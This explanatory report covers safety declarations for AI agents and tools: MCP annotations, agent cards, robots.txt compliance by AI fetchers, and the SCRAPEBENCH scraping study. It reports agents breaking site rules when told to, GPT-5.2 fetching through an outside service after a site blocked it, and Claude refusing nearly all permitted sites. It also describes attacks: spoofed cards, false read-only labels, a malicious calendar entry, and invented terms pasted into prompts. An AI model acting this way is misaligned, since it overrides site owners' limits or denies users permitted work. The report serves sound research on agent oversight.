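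Server developers and host developers often leave it to each other to ask the user before a destructive call. The developer of one mapping server turned off its confirmation step by default, explaining that hosts check destructive calls themselves. Another server has a tool that deletes a whole database. If the host can pass a question to the user, the tool asks before deleting. Otherwise, it deletes without asking.

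Yao and colleagues calculate what would happen if every host asked the user for approval unless a tool declared itself read-only or non-destructive. The share of unapproved combinations would fall to 5.4%, because hosts would ask whenever an annotation was missing. But users would also be asked about 82.6% of combinations involving harmless tools that the researchers' software had flagged, up from 32.5%, and might start approving everything without reading.

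The remaining 5.4% involve destructive tools that are declared safe. This share rises to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts and toolkits when the researchers include tools their software had missed. Some of these declarations may reflect disagreement about what counts as destructive. People who rechecked a sample were sure about 56 tools and disagreed with the label on five, all of which were labelled destructive but which they judged harmless or reversible.

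A tool's written description can also be wrong. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) deals with tools whose code doesn't match their descriptions, and recommends that hosts check for such mismatches before offering a tool to a model.

### Agent cards

Google released the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 to let one company's agent give work to another's. An agent's operator publishes a description, called an agent card, at /.well-known/agent-card.json. A shortened card for an invented route planner might look like this:

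```
{
  "name": "Route Planner",
  "description": "Plans driving routes",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
  "skills": [ { "id": "route", "name": "Plan a route" } ]
}
```

A full card also gives the address and the format for sending tasks. Another agent reads the list of skills to decide whether to send the planner any work. That agent can't see the planner's model, tools or plans, so it relies heavily on the card.

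The card mainly advertises the agent and gives its connection details. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists no required fields for safety tests or limits on what the agent may do. An operator could mention them in the description, but other agents would have no standard field to check.

Clients can discover some false statements quickly. If a card lists live updates but the agent can't send them, the first request for them will fail. A claim that the agent handles customers' data carefully is much harder to check.

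Operators can sign their cards, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, recommends that clients verify the signatures. Otherwise, an attacker could copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that clients send their work to the attacker. A client can't tell from a valid signature whether to trust the key's owner. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) points out that the card also doesn't prove which software is running. Because a card's text may go straight into another agent's model, Ghumare advises treating it as untrusted, and Marro and colleagues advise the same for permission files.

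More than 150 organisations support the protocol, but nobody seems to have published a count of the agents that have cards, or measured how many cards are accurate or signed. Counting them is difficult because the protocol has no standard registry.

### What developers disclose about safety

To find out how an agent behaves under test, people have to look for its developer's own documents. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had made public about 30 agents. They looked for 45 pieces of information on each, 1,350 in total, and found nothing public for 227. According to the index's website, the gaps are concentrated in safety and in how agents interact with websites and other systems.

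| What developers disclosed | Agents |
|---|---|
| Results of their own safety tests | 5 of 30 |
| Information about testing by outsiders | 7 of 30 |
| A system card (a report on capabilities and risks) for the agent itself | 4 of 30 |
| Safety tests of the agent's actions, among the most autonomous agents | 4 of 13 |

The AI Agent Index lists the four in the last row as ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, so these figures show how much developers disclose, not how safe their agents are. The figures also describe agents from 2025, and developers have released many more since.

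The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* explains that some developers publish safety information about the language model but little about the agent they built on it. Tests of a model answering questions may not show what happens when the same model can spend money or delete files. Only five of the 30 agents studied had published security incidents or concerns. A company choosing an agent can't tell whether the other 25 had no problems or had problems that nobody reported.

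## Do AI agents follow the rules they can read?

A site's rules can affect an AI agent only if its software fetches them, which is up to the company that makes the agent. Unless the software also enforces the rules, the language model determines whether the agent follows them. One study from November 2026 measured whether companies' software fetches the rules, and another from the same month measured whether models act on them.

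### Whose software requests robots.txt

Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, put test pages on two websites of their own and asked AI models questions about the pages. They added a company-specific tag to every address so they could tell whose software had fetched a page even if it used a false name.

| Company | Name its fetcher gives | Requests per question (median) | Network addresses used | Requests robots.txt |
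|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | 47 | Yes |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | 235 | No |
| xAI | Safari or Chrome | 6 | 7,774 | None traced to xAI |

Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. It kept its copy for 60 to 70 minutes, so a new rule could take about an hour to take effect. The result for xAI is less certain, because the researchers couldn't add their tag to the address of robots.txt and had no other way to recognise a fetcher that identifies itself as a browser.

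Chen and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and xAI do not honour robots.txt, but they never tested a site that banned the fetchers. Their own two sites allowed every crawler on every page, and they used other people's sites only if robots.txt allowed all the fetchers. The conclusion is still reasonable for OpenAI, because its fetcher never requests the file and so could obey it only by chance or by using a copy from another OpenAI crawler. For Anthropic, the study shows only that its fetcher reads the rules, though Anthropic says the fetcher also respects them.

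The researchers also tested ten consumer apps. One requested robots.txt before fetching a page, and five did not. The other four either gave an unclear result or fetched no page.

Besides robots.txt, these companies ignored the Retry-After header, which an overloaded server can send to ask a program to wait before trying again. Chen and colleagues asked for ten seconds, and none of the three fetchers waited and then retried. Anthropic's gave up after one attempt, which spared the server further requests. OpenAI's retried too soon after one kind of error and gave up after another, and xAI's sent its usual overlapping requests.

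Site owners can also use a header called Cache-Control to limit how long others reuse a copy of a page, or to ask them to keep no copy, with the setting "no-store". OpenAI and xAI reused pages under all 19 settings the researchers tried. Anthropic ignored no-store until at least 15 October 2026, but from 17 October its fetcher requested such pages again for every question. Anthropic made this change in its own software, without needing a new standard. The change was incomplete, though, because on one public site that sends no-store, Anthropic's tool usually answered from a copy more than ten days old.

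### Should an assistant count as a browser?

OpenAI says in its documentation that ChatGPT-User visits pages when people ask ChatGPT questions, and that "because these actions are initiated by a user, robots.txt rules may not apply". It still promises that GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, which supplies ChatGPT's search results, will follow robots.txt.

The exemption dates from 9 December 2025, when OpenAI removed ChatGPT-User from the sentence in its documentation that had applied robots.txt to all three programs, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. ChatGPT's built-in assistant still obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues tested it in November 2024.

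According to Search Engine Journal, Perplexity says its user-triggered fetcher generally ignores robots.txt, for the same reason OpenAI gives, while Anthropic's policy is to follow robots.txt even for user-triggered fetches.

There is a good argument for OpenAI's view. Browsers have never read robots.txt, and someone who may open a page in a browser can reasonably have a program open it instead. The current robots.txt standard is written for crawlers, and Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers. A single visit also puts little load on a server, and the file was originally meant to prevent heavy loads.

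However, the person often asks a question without requesting a particular page, and the assistant chooses what to read. Chen and colleagues cite an audit of ChatGPT and Claude in which one question could trigger 10 to 40 fetches. The sites' owners may gain no visitors from these fetches.

Companies also reuse a page fetched for one customer to answer others, which a browser does not do. Chen and colleagues put several secret codes on a page, asked about one of them from one account, and then asked about a different code from another customer's account. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and xAI's models answered correctly without fetching the page again, so they must have used a stored copy. OpenAI fetched a fresh copy after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI could keep using an old one for a day or more. Site owners get fewer visits this way, but their server records no longer show how often anyone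 uses a page.

An AI assistant is most like a browser when a person gives it a particular address, and least like one when it runs its own search and keeps what it finds. OpenAI's documentation covers both under the name ChatGPT-User, so a site owner can't use robots.txt to allow only one of them.

OpenAI may also have more to lose by obeying, because more sites disallow ChatGPT-User than any other fetcher of its kind, according to Search Engine Journal. In the same data, only 9% of European sites and 26% of North American ones disallow Claude-User, so Anthropic loses access to fewer pages by keeping its promise.

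A site owner can still block ChatGPT-User at the server, because OpenAI gives the program a distinct name and publishes the network addresses it uses. xAI's fetcher is much harder to block. It used a new address for almost every request, and when Chen and colleagues checked 100 of its requests by hand, 62 came from the networks of internet or phone companies, which ordinary visitors also use.

### What TollBit's 2026 figures count

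TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) reports that about 15% of the page-fetching programs it identified reached closed pages on European sites. This can't be compared with TollBit's figures for 2025, which are shares of requests rather than of programs.

The figure of nearly half for ChatGPT-User is a share of the European sites that named it in robots.txt. Measuring by site makes fetchers that visit more often look worse. If two fetchers each open a closed page on 1% of their visits, the one that visits a site 100 times has a 63% chance of opening at least one closed page there, and the one that visits five times has a 5% chance. ChatGPT-User could therefore top the list partly because so many people use ChatGPT.

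TollBit also can't count fetchers it doesn't recognise. It would probably mistake software that poses as Safari, as xAI's does, for a human visitor.

The kind of traffic in dispute is growing. TollBit reports that visits by bots that fetch pages to support an answer rose by about 33% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while training crawls fell by about 15% (TechRadar, *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*).

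### Six models told to scrape

In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) asked six models to scrape the landing pages of 1,895 popular websites. The researchers classed 1,626 of the sites as prohibiting this in robots.txt or their terms of service. Each model had one tool, which could fetch any address and be used up to five times. The tool did not enforce any rules, so each model decided for itself whether to comply. A model complied with a prohibition if it fetched nothing from the site except robots.txt and legal pages.

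When the prompt contained only the task, compliance was close to zero for five of the models and 11% for Grok 4.20. Adding a remark that most websites have legal terms about scraping made little difference, and no model's compliance exceeded 5.7%. An instruction to comply with the site's rules raised compliance to 40.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 26.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Pasting the text of the rules into the prompt had a much larger effect, even without an instruction to obey them. Claude complied on 83.6% of the sites, Gemini on 75.2% and GPT-5.2 on 73.9%, while Qwen3 Max stayed at 2.9%. The table compares three of the other prompts.

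| Model | Links to the rules | Rules pasted in, with a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.5% | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4.7% | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3 Max | 7.6% | 13.8% | 1.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7.9% | 59.7% | 0.6% |

Claude's result under the neutral prompt seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that Anthropic's fetcher almost always checks robots.txt first. The results differ because Anthropic built the check into its fetcher, while the benchmark gave Claude a tool without one. A developer who connects a Claude model to their own tool may therefore get an agent that ignores rules Anthropic's own products would check.

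Even when the researchers pasted in the rules and told Claude to comply, it broke them on 17.6% of the sites. This result also matters for the permission files that Marro and colleagues propose, because their software puts a site's plain-language guidelines into the model's instructions.

### Why did reading the rules help so little?

When the prompt contained links, GPT-5.2 opened robots.txt every time and the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but it complied on only 14.2% of the sites. The design of the test probably explains part of this apparent disregard for the rules.

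The fetching tool returned only the first 8,000 characters of a page, whereas the researchers included up to 100,000 characters when they pasted in the terms. A model that followed a link may never have reached the clause about scraping. Some links were also wrong, such as the one for Microsoft's terms, which led to a page about recycling. Claude identified the error, found no ban in robots.txt and fetched the landing page, which counted as a violation.

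For 1,024 of the 1,626 sites (63%), the terms of service prohibited scraping but robots.txt did not. Imperial and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons the agents gave for a sample of violations. In 69.7% of the cases with a stated reason, the agent had relied on robots.txt, which allowed the visit, and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as permission.

An agent that followed robots.txt perfectly but ignored the terms would therefore have complied on at most 602 sites, or 37%. The actual rate could be much lower, because the researchers counted a robots.txt file as a prohibition if it barred any AI crawler by name. A rule for ClaudeBot doesn't apply to their own tool, which used the name AcademicResearchBot, so an agent could read such a file correctly and still be counted as violating it.

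Imperial and colleagues also interpreted the terms broadly, treating a ban on copying or reproducing content as a ban on scraping even if the terms never mentioned automated programs. Lawyers could disagree about whether such a clause covers one visit to a public landing page, and the researchers do not claim that any particular fetch was illegal.

These problems affect the absolute scores more than they affect the change from pasting in the rules, since the sites and labels were the same with and without the pasted text. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 could not have scored above 70% without following many prohibitions that appeared only in the terms, so they could often interpret the terms correctly when given the full text.

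The benchmark tests only whether a model will fetch one public page, which does little harm, so the results may not carry over to an agent that posts messages or spends money over several hours. Models may also respond differently to the word "scrape" than to a request to read a page. The tested models date from around February 2026, and at least some of their developers have since released newer ones.

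### Refusing when nothing is forbidden

An agent that refuses every task complies perfectly, so the researchers also measured how often the models refused on the 269 sites they had classed as not prohibiting scraping. Claude's 99.7% compliance when told to ignore the rules means very little, because it also refused on 98.5% of those sites. Imperial and colleagues suspect that the words "ignore the terms of service" triggered a blanket refusal.

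Subtracting one refusal rate from the other shows how well an agent, or a person, distinguishes the two kinds of site.

| Who decided | Prompt | Refused where prohibited | Refused where not prohibited | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Told to ignore the rules | 99.7% | 98.5% | 1.2 |
| Claude | Rules pasted in | 83.6% | 8.2% | 75.4 |
| Gemini | Rules pasted in | 75.2% | 1.5% | 73.7 |
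| People | Task only | 48.9% | 38.9% | 10.0 |
| People | Links to the rules | 57.3% | 42.8% | 14.5 |
| People | Links and a legal warning | 65.1% | 45.8% | 19.3 |

The people in the table were 180 Americans recruited online. Each looked at 15 sites and clicked either "Scrape this site" or "Do not scrape". (The first button only displayed a saved copy of the page.) When given links to the terms, they opened them for 38.9% of the sites that prohibited scraping, much less often than most of the models did. People who had opened the terms complied more often (67.1%) than those who hadn't (55.7%).

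Imperial and colleagues say that people and agents complied at comparable rates, but this is true only for some prompts. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, people refused on about half of the sites that prohibited scraping, while most of the models refused on almost none. The comparison is also uneven because people had one button to scrape and another to refuse, while the models had only an instruction to scrape. Many participants may have been wary of an unfamiliar request, which would explain why they also refused so often on sites that didn't prohibit scraping.

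### Users who want to avoid the rules

Most of the models usually ignored a site's rules when one sentence from the user told them to. With that instruction, GPT-5.2, Kimi, Qwen and Grok each followed the rules on fewer than 12% of the prohibited sites.

Most of the models stopped checking the site itself when the prompt already contained the text of its rules. Claude opened robots.txt in every case when the prompt had only links, but in only 1.6% of cases when it also included the text and a legal warning. GPT-5.2 was the exception and still opened the file 71% of the time. Imperial and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by pasting in invented terms that allow scraping, although they did not test it.

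On 409 sites (21.6%), GPT-5.2 also read content through an outside service that fetches pages for others, without being asked to. In a few cases it did this after the site had blocked its direct request. The site's server then receives the service's request instead of the agent's, so the owner can't tell which agent is reading the page.

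## Which features would make safety declarations for agents work?

Ads.txt spread quickly and large buyers enforced it, while Do Not Track and ai.txt changed very little. The seven signals differ in what someone gives up by obeying them, who can detect a false declaration or a violated request, and who has to take part.

| Signal | Who pays for obeying | Can others detect a lie or violation? | Can anyone refuse service? | Legal force | Agreed meaning | Default | Who has to act |
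|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Crawler's operator: little for search, more for AI training | Yes, if the crawler gives its real name | Yes, but blocking Google costs search visitors | Some in the EU | Yes for crawling, less so for AI | No file allows everything | A few search and AI companies |
| P3P | Sites whose practices the browser rejects | Rarely | Yes, the browser | On paper | Yes, but complex | A missing token denies the practice | One browser maker and every site |
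| Do Not Track | Advertising companies | Rarely | Only blocking tools | None | No | Off, except in Internet Explorer 10 | Thousands of companies |
| security.txt | The publisher, in staff time | Yes, by writing to the address | No | Little | Yes | No file | Each organisation alone |
| ai.txt | AI developers | Rarely | No | Untested | No, five versions | Differs by version | A few AI developers |
| Global Privacy Control | Businesses that sell data | Partly, by watching a browser's connections | No | Strong in California | Yes, set by law | Mostly off | Every business the law covers |
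| ads.txt | Publishers, in a few hours' work | Mostly, from the exchanges' records | Yes, advertisers | None | Yes | Google's buying software excludes sites without a file | A few large buyers |

### What separates the successes from the failures

Receivers are more likely to obey a request if they lose little by doing so. Search engines followed robots.txt for decades because it kept them from few pages they wanted, while advertising companies that honoured Do Not Track would have lost data they made money from. But a signal that takes little effort to adopt can still be rare, as security.txt is.

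Ads.txt succeeded where P3P failed in large part because advertisers can check ads.txt files, while browsers had to take P3P policies on trust. But detection does little if violators rarely face consequences. Many sites ignore Global Privacy Control (GPC) even though violations are fairly easy to spot.

A trading partner can impose a loss by refusing service, as Google did when it filtered out sellers missing from ads.txt files. Refusal backfired with P3P because Internet Explorer rewarded sites for making a privacy statement without checking whether it was true.

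The law can also penalize sites that ignore a signal or make a false declaration. Do Not Track and GPC are almost the same header, but only GPC has a law behind it, and far more sites act on GPC. P3P shows that a legal duty isn't enough if nobody enforces it. Cranor (2002) discussed a scheme to get past Internet Explorer's filter by adding an extra token that basically meant "just kidding". She warned that a site using the token would still be making a statement about its privacy practices, and that many people thought the US Federal Trade Commission would consider this deceptive.

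An agreed meaning for a signal matters mainly to parties that want to comply. Companies had an excuse to ignore Do Not Track because nobody had settled what counted as tracking. But sites misused P3P even though it defined every token.

Defaults have worked better when they applied to the recipients of a signal rather than its senders. Google's default for ad buyers pushed publishers to create ads.txt files, while Microsoft's default for browser users gave advertisers a reason to dismiss Do Not Track.

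Finally, a signal spreads more easily, and its errors are easier to correct, if only a few parties have to act. Leon and colleagues calculated that companies hosting several sites could have cut the share of faulty P3P policies from 34% to under 15% by fixing their own policies. ai.txt also depended on only a few AI developers, but the largest had no reason to give up training data.

None of these features was enough alone. Some signals worked because both sides gained from them, as with security.txt and with robots.txt before AI training. Others worked because somebody could both check compliance and penalize violations, as with ads.txt and, less reliably, GPC. Safety declarations for agents will often involve conflicting interests, since a tool's developer wants fewer warnings and its user wants accurate ones. Most of these declarations will therefore need both checks and penalties.

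### Statements that software can check and act on

Many tools already have inaccurate descriptions. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* used a language model to compare tools' descriptions with their code. The model flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools (9.9%), and 35% of servers had at least one flagged tool. The most common fault was a description of functions the code didn't have.

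One tool in that study offered to run queries "safely" on a salaries database, but it ran any command it received and made the changes permanent. Software can check a narrower claim, such as that the tool's database account has read-only access, but it can't check a word like "safely".

Another tool submitted orders to a financial exchange. According to its description, the user had to approve each order, but the code submitted them directly. An approval step is safer in the host application, because the tool's developer can't remove it. The Model Context Protocol blog similarly distinguishes hints from contracts. If a statement is useful only when it is true, the blog advises putting the rule in the software that grants permissions or runs the tool. Rules that only the language model reads are weaker. In the scraping benchmark, even the most compliant model broke rules in its prompt.

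Hosts should treat a missing or invalid declaration as a warning. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Developer mode*, for example, ChatGPT treats any tool without a read-only label as one that can change things, and by default it requires the user's confirmation for such tools.

The permission files that Marro and colleagues propose for websites let agents ignore new fields they don't recognise, so that the format can grow. This means agents can miss restrictions. Suppose a site permits purchases and later adds a field that limits them to €50. An older agent would skip the limit and treat the permission as unconditional, much as Internet Explorer skipped tokens it didn't know. An agent can safely ignore an unknown field that only describes something, but if the field might restrict an action, the agent should ask its user first.

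A short vocabulary is easier to use correctly. Participants in the workshop that Nottingham and Krishnan describe generally agreed that a complex one was unlikely to succeed. The Model Context Protocol blog suggests asking what a host would do differently because of each new term. Anthropic keeps the labels simple by restricting the tools. It rejects a tool from its directory if one general-purpose function can both read and change data, so the developer has to split the tool into parts that a yes-or-no label can describe accurately.

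Declarations about agents also need an end date, but security.txt shows that a script can renew a date without anyone checking the contents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a disclosure for each deployment of an agent, covering what the agent may do, how autonomously and under what containment. The disclosure is valid for a set period and lists events that end it early. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) similarly recommends that providers of high-risk systems keep snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and policies, and reassess the agent if its behaviour drifts too far. For a simple tool, the declaration could include a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the code, so that any change to the code would invalidate the declaration.

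Developers also need to keep other people's rules separate from the user's instructions. Anthropic rejects tool descriptions that tell its model Claude how to behave, for example by directing it to software the user didn't request. Marro and colleagues recommend limiting which parts of a site's file can influence critical actions. One way is to let the file stop an action or require approval for it, but never start one. A malicious site could then obstruct an agent on the site's pages but couldn't use the file to make the agent send an email.

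### Who stands behind the statement?

A few large agent developers could make declarations matter, as Google did with ads.txt. Anthropic and OpenAI already require annotations on tools in their directories. Missing annotations account for 30% of Anthropic's rejections, and OpenAI calls wrong or missing labels a common reason for rejection. Outside such directories, developers have less reason to annotate their tools. Trofimov and Novikov found that one publisher supplied 45% of the tools in their count and labelled all of them, while 47% of the other publishers' tools had no annotations.

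A directory can require labels more easily than it can verify them. Anthropic scans every submission automatically, but its reviewers run each tool only for a "Verified" listing. It offers that listing to connectors it considers especially useful. Anthropic's terms also allow it to test any listed server's security and remove servers that fall below its standards. This is more checking than the privacy certifier TRUSTe appears to have done for P3P. But a company that runs a directory benefits from having many tools in it, so it isn't a fully independent judge.

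Independent testers need to examine the claim that users rely on. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, from an examination of whether one system stays within its mandate. If a company declares that its agent never spends more than €100 without approval, the certificate would show that the company has procedures for overseeing its agents, but only the examination would test whether the agent keeps to that limit.

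Providers usually assess their own high-risk AI systems under EU law, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*. Outside assessment is compulsory for certain biometric systems and for AI covered by EU product safety rules. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading agent audits by their independence. Testers should also publish both passes and failures and, unlike TRUSTe, charge the same fee for either.

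*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that AI developers would gain from credible outside audits, because customers could rely on one shared assessment instead of each doing their own. An audit might also help a developer in court. But these benefits could also tempt developers to choose a lenient auditor, so the results would still need to be published.

Someone also has to be liable for a false declaration. If the only name on it is a username, the developer can abandon that name and publish the same tool under another. The reliability profile addresses this by naming an accountable owner for each deployment and, at its third level, an independent assessor.

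Insurers could add pressure for accurate declarations. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that they may require an independent evaluation before covering an AI system. An insurer that pays for the damage has more reason to check than a certifier that earns a fee for each certificate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring agents, cites AIUC-1, a 2025 standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. These are still mostly proposals, and none of this work measures whether audits or insurance make agents' declarations more accurate.

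Developers also need to benefit from declaring their agents honestly, or they will be tempted to disguise them. Marro and colleagues hope that sites will focus on blocking agents that break published rules, instead of blocking all agents. *Delegation Rights* (2026) goes further with an economic model in which certification limits a platform's power to exclude agents that users have authorised, so a developer would gain access by passing the test.

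A safety declaration works only if the site can tell that the agent visiting it is the one that passed the assessment. Otherwise a dishonest agent could present an honest agent's certificate. The reliability profile relies on digital credentials that link a running agent to its assessed deployment. Signed requests, as in Web Bot Auth, identify the operator but don't establish this link.

### A tool that falsely declares itself read-only

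Suppose a developer describes a tool as finding duplicate photos, but the tool also deletes them. The developer has noticed that people stop using the tool if they have to approve every call, and so labels it read-only.

Under an arrangement like P3P, the host asks the user before running a tool that has no annotations or has one that warns of danger, and runs any other tool without asking. A stricter host asks before running any tool without a valid read-only label, and enforces the label on tools that have one.

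| What the developer declares | P3P-like host | Stricter host |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Destructive, which is accurate | Asks the user | Asks the user, then allows the deletion |
| An invented annotation, "honk" | Runs the tool | Asks the user |
| Read-only, which is false | Runs the tool, and the photos disappear | Runs the tool, but the deletion fails |

Suppose a developer gains 10 by avoiding the approval step and loses 100 if exposed. If the chance of exposure under the P3P-like arrangement is 2%, the expected loss is only 2, so the developer gains by lying. A host that trusted every read-only label would often risk accepting a false one. Trofimov and Novikov found that at least 52.8% of the tools they counted are labeled read-only, or 26.0% without the largest publisher. They didn't run the tools, so nobody knows how many of these labels are true.

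A better arrangement could work as follows:

1. The developer submits one version of the tool under a legal name and accepts liability for false labels.
2. A tester runs it on a folder of sample photos and compares the folder before and after.
3. The host gives the tool permission to read the user's photos but not to change them, because the developer declared it read-only.
4. If the tool tries to delete a photo, the operating system refuses and the host reports the attempt to the directory.
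5. The directory suspends the tool for all hosts. The developer has to correct the label, and any new version needs a new test.

If testing and reporting raise the chance of exposure to 50%, the expected loss rises to 50. The third step matters more because a tool that behaved well during the test and tried to delete photos later would still have no permission to do so. The developer would gain almost nothing from the lie, since the label that removes the approval step also removes the tool's permission to delete.

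This works best for a tool on the user's own computer. If the photos are stored with an online storage company, the host can give the tool an access token that permits only reading. If the tool's developer also stores the photos, the host can't prevent the deletion, and the user has to rely on testing, liability and backups.

A tool can be accurately labeled read-only and still cause harm. The study of inconsistent descriptions found a tool that claimed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. In *Action Confirmation for Read only tool*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked why ChatGPT kept requesting approval for a read-only app. The reply was that the label doesn't automatically exempt an app from approval, because tools that only read can still leak data. The host in the photo example should therefore also limit which network addresses the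 tool can contact.

### Do seven cases prove anything?

These features come from seven signals whose outcomes were already known. Seven yes-or-no features can combine in 128 ways, so seven cases can't show which features matter most. A different theory could probably explain the same results.

Some of the evidence is stronger than a comparison of cases whose outcomes are already known. For example, adoption of ads.txt jumped soon after Google announced its filter. Do Not Track and GPC also make a fairly close comparison, although they appeared about a decade apart and are requests for different things.

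Cranor also identified some of the problems early, warning about meaningless P3P tokens ten years before Google and Microsoft argued over them. While the Do Not Track negotiations were still under way, Cranor (2013) wrote in *Necessary But Not Sufficient* that the discussions of privacy icons and Do Not Track resembled those in the 1990s.

The comparison with web signals is weakest on problems that only agents have. For example, an agent may behave differently when it is being tested, which a list of advertising sellers can't do. The account given here predicts that false read-only labels will become more common on hosts that reward the label without checking it. Researchers could test this by comparing tools' labels with their code every year.

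### Would strict rules shut out harmless tools and agents?

Automated checks would shut out some tools whose descriptions are consistent. In a test on 400 real tools, the software in the study of inconsistent descriptions was right 96.75% of the time. Its published scores imply that it wrongly flagged 8 of 203 consistent tools, a false-alarm rate of about 4%, and missed 5 of 197 inconsistent ones.

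Inconsistent tools made up about half of that test but are much rarer in practice, so a larger share of flags would be false alarms. If the same error rates applied to the 17,030 tools with usable descriptions, about 600 of the 1,907 flagged tools would be accurate. A directory that rejected every flagged tool would turn away roughly one accurate tool for every two inconsistent ones.

When a tool fails a check, a host can ask the user for approval or run the tool with fewer permissions while a person reviews it, rather than exclude it. But it shouldn't ask too often. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, developers of autonomous agents already see approval requests as friction and prefer sandboxing (running a tool in an isolated environment). Restricting permissions automatically is better for ordinary tools, and hosts can save approval requests for deleting, sending and spending.

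Small developers may struggle to pay for an outside audit. A free automated test would be enough for simple claims, such as that an agent is read-only. Audits make more sense for agents that can spend large sums or affect many people.

### Could declarations displace stronger safeguards?

The Do Not Track negotiations gave the advertising industry an argument against legislation. Some tool developers now rely on hosts to provide a confirmation step that many hosts lack. Participants in a workshop on AI opt-outs broadly agreed to leave enforcement and auditing out of the first round of standards work.

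A host can avoid part of the problem by accepting anyone's declaration if it adds a safeguard, but accepting one that removes a safeguard only if the host can verify or enforce it. For example, the host would always request approval before using a tool declared destructive, but would ignore a claim that a tool is harmless until the host had restricted that tool's permissions. The Model Context Protocol blog similarly advises hosts to base their safety guarantees on controls that don't depend on annotations.

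No rule inside the software can stop companies from citing a voluntary format to argue against a law. Legislators can reduce that risk by asking for evidence of compliance, not just adoption figures, which on their own would have made Do Not Track look like a success.

### Harms that no declaration can prevent

An attacker won't declare an attack, and a developer can't declare a flaw that nobody has found. Developers often leave out even known risks. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* found security guidance in only 7% of tools' descriptions.

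Some dangers arise only when an agent combines tools. The Model Context Protocol blog describes what the programmer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. Researchers demonstrated an attack with a malicious calendar entry, a calendar tool and a tool that runs code. Each tool could have had an accurate label, but its developer couldn't have declared the danger, because only the host can see all the tools the user has installed.

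An agent can also cause harm through actions that are each correct. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has €1,500 for a trip and books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a nonrefundable flight. Accurate labels on both tools would not have prevented this, but a way to hold a booking before paying might have.

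Other people may also act on an agent's mistake before the agent can correct it. For example, a supplier may already have ordered materials by the time an agent withdraws an offer. A declaration can identify the action as irreversible in advance, but it can't undo the supplier's order.
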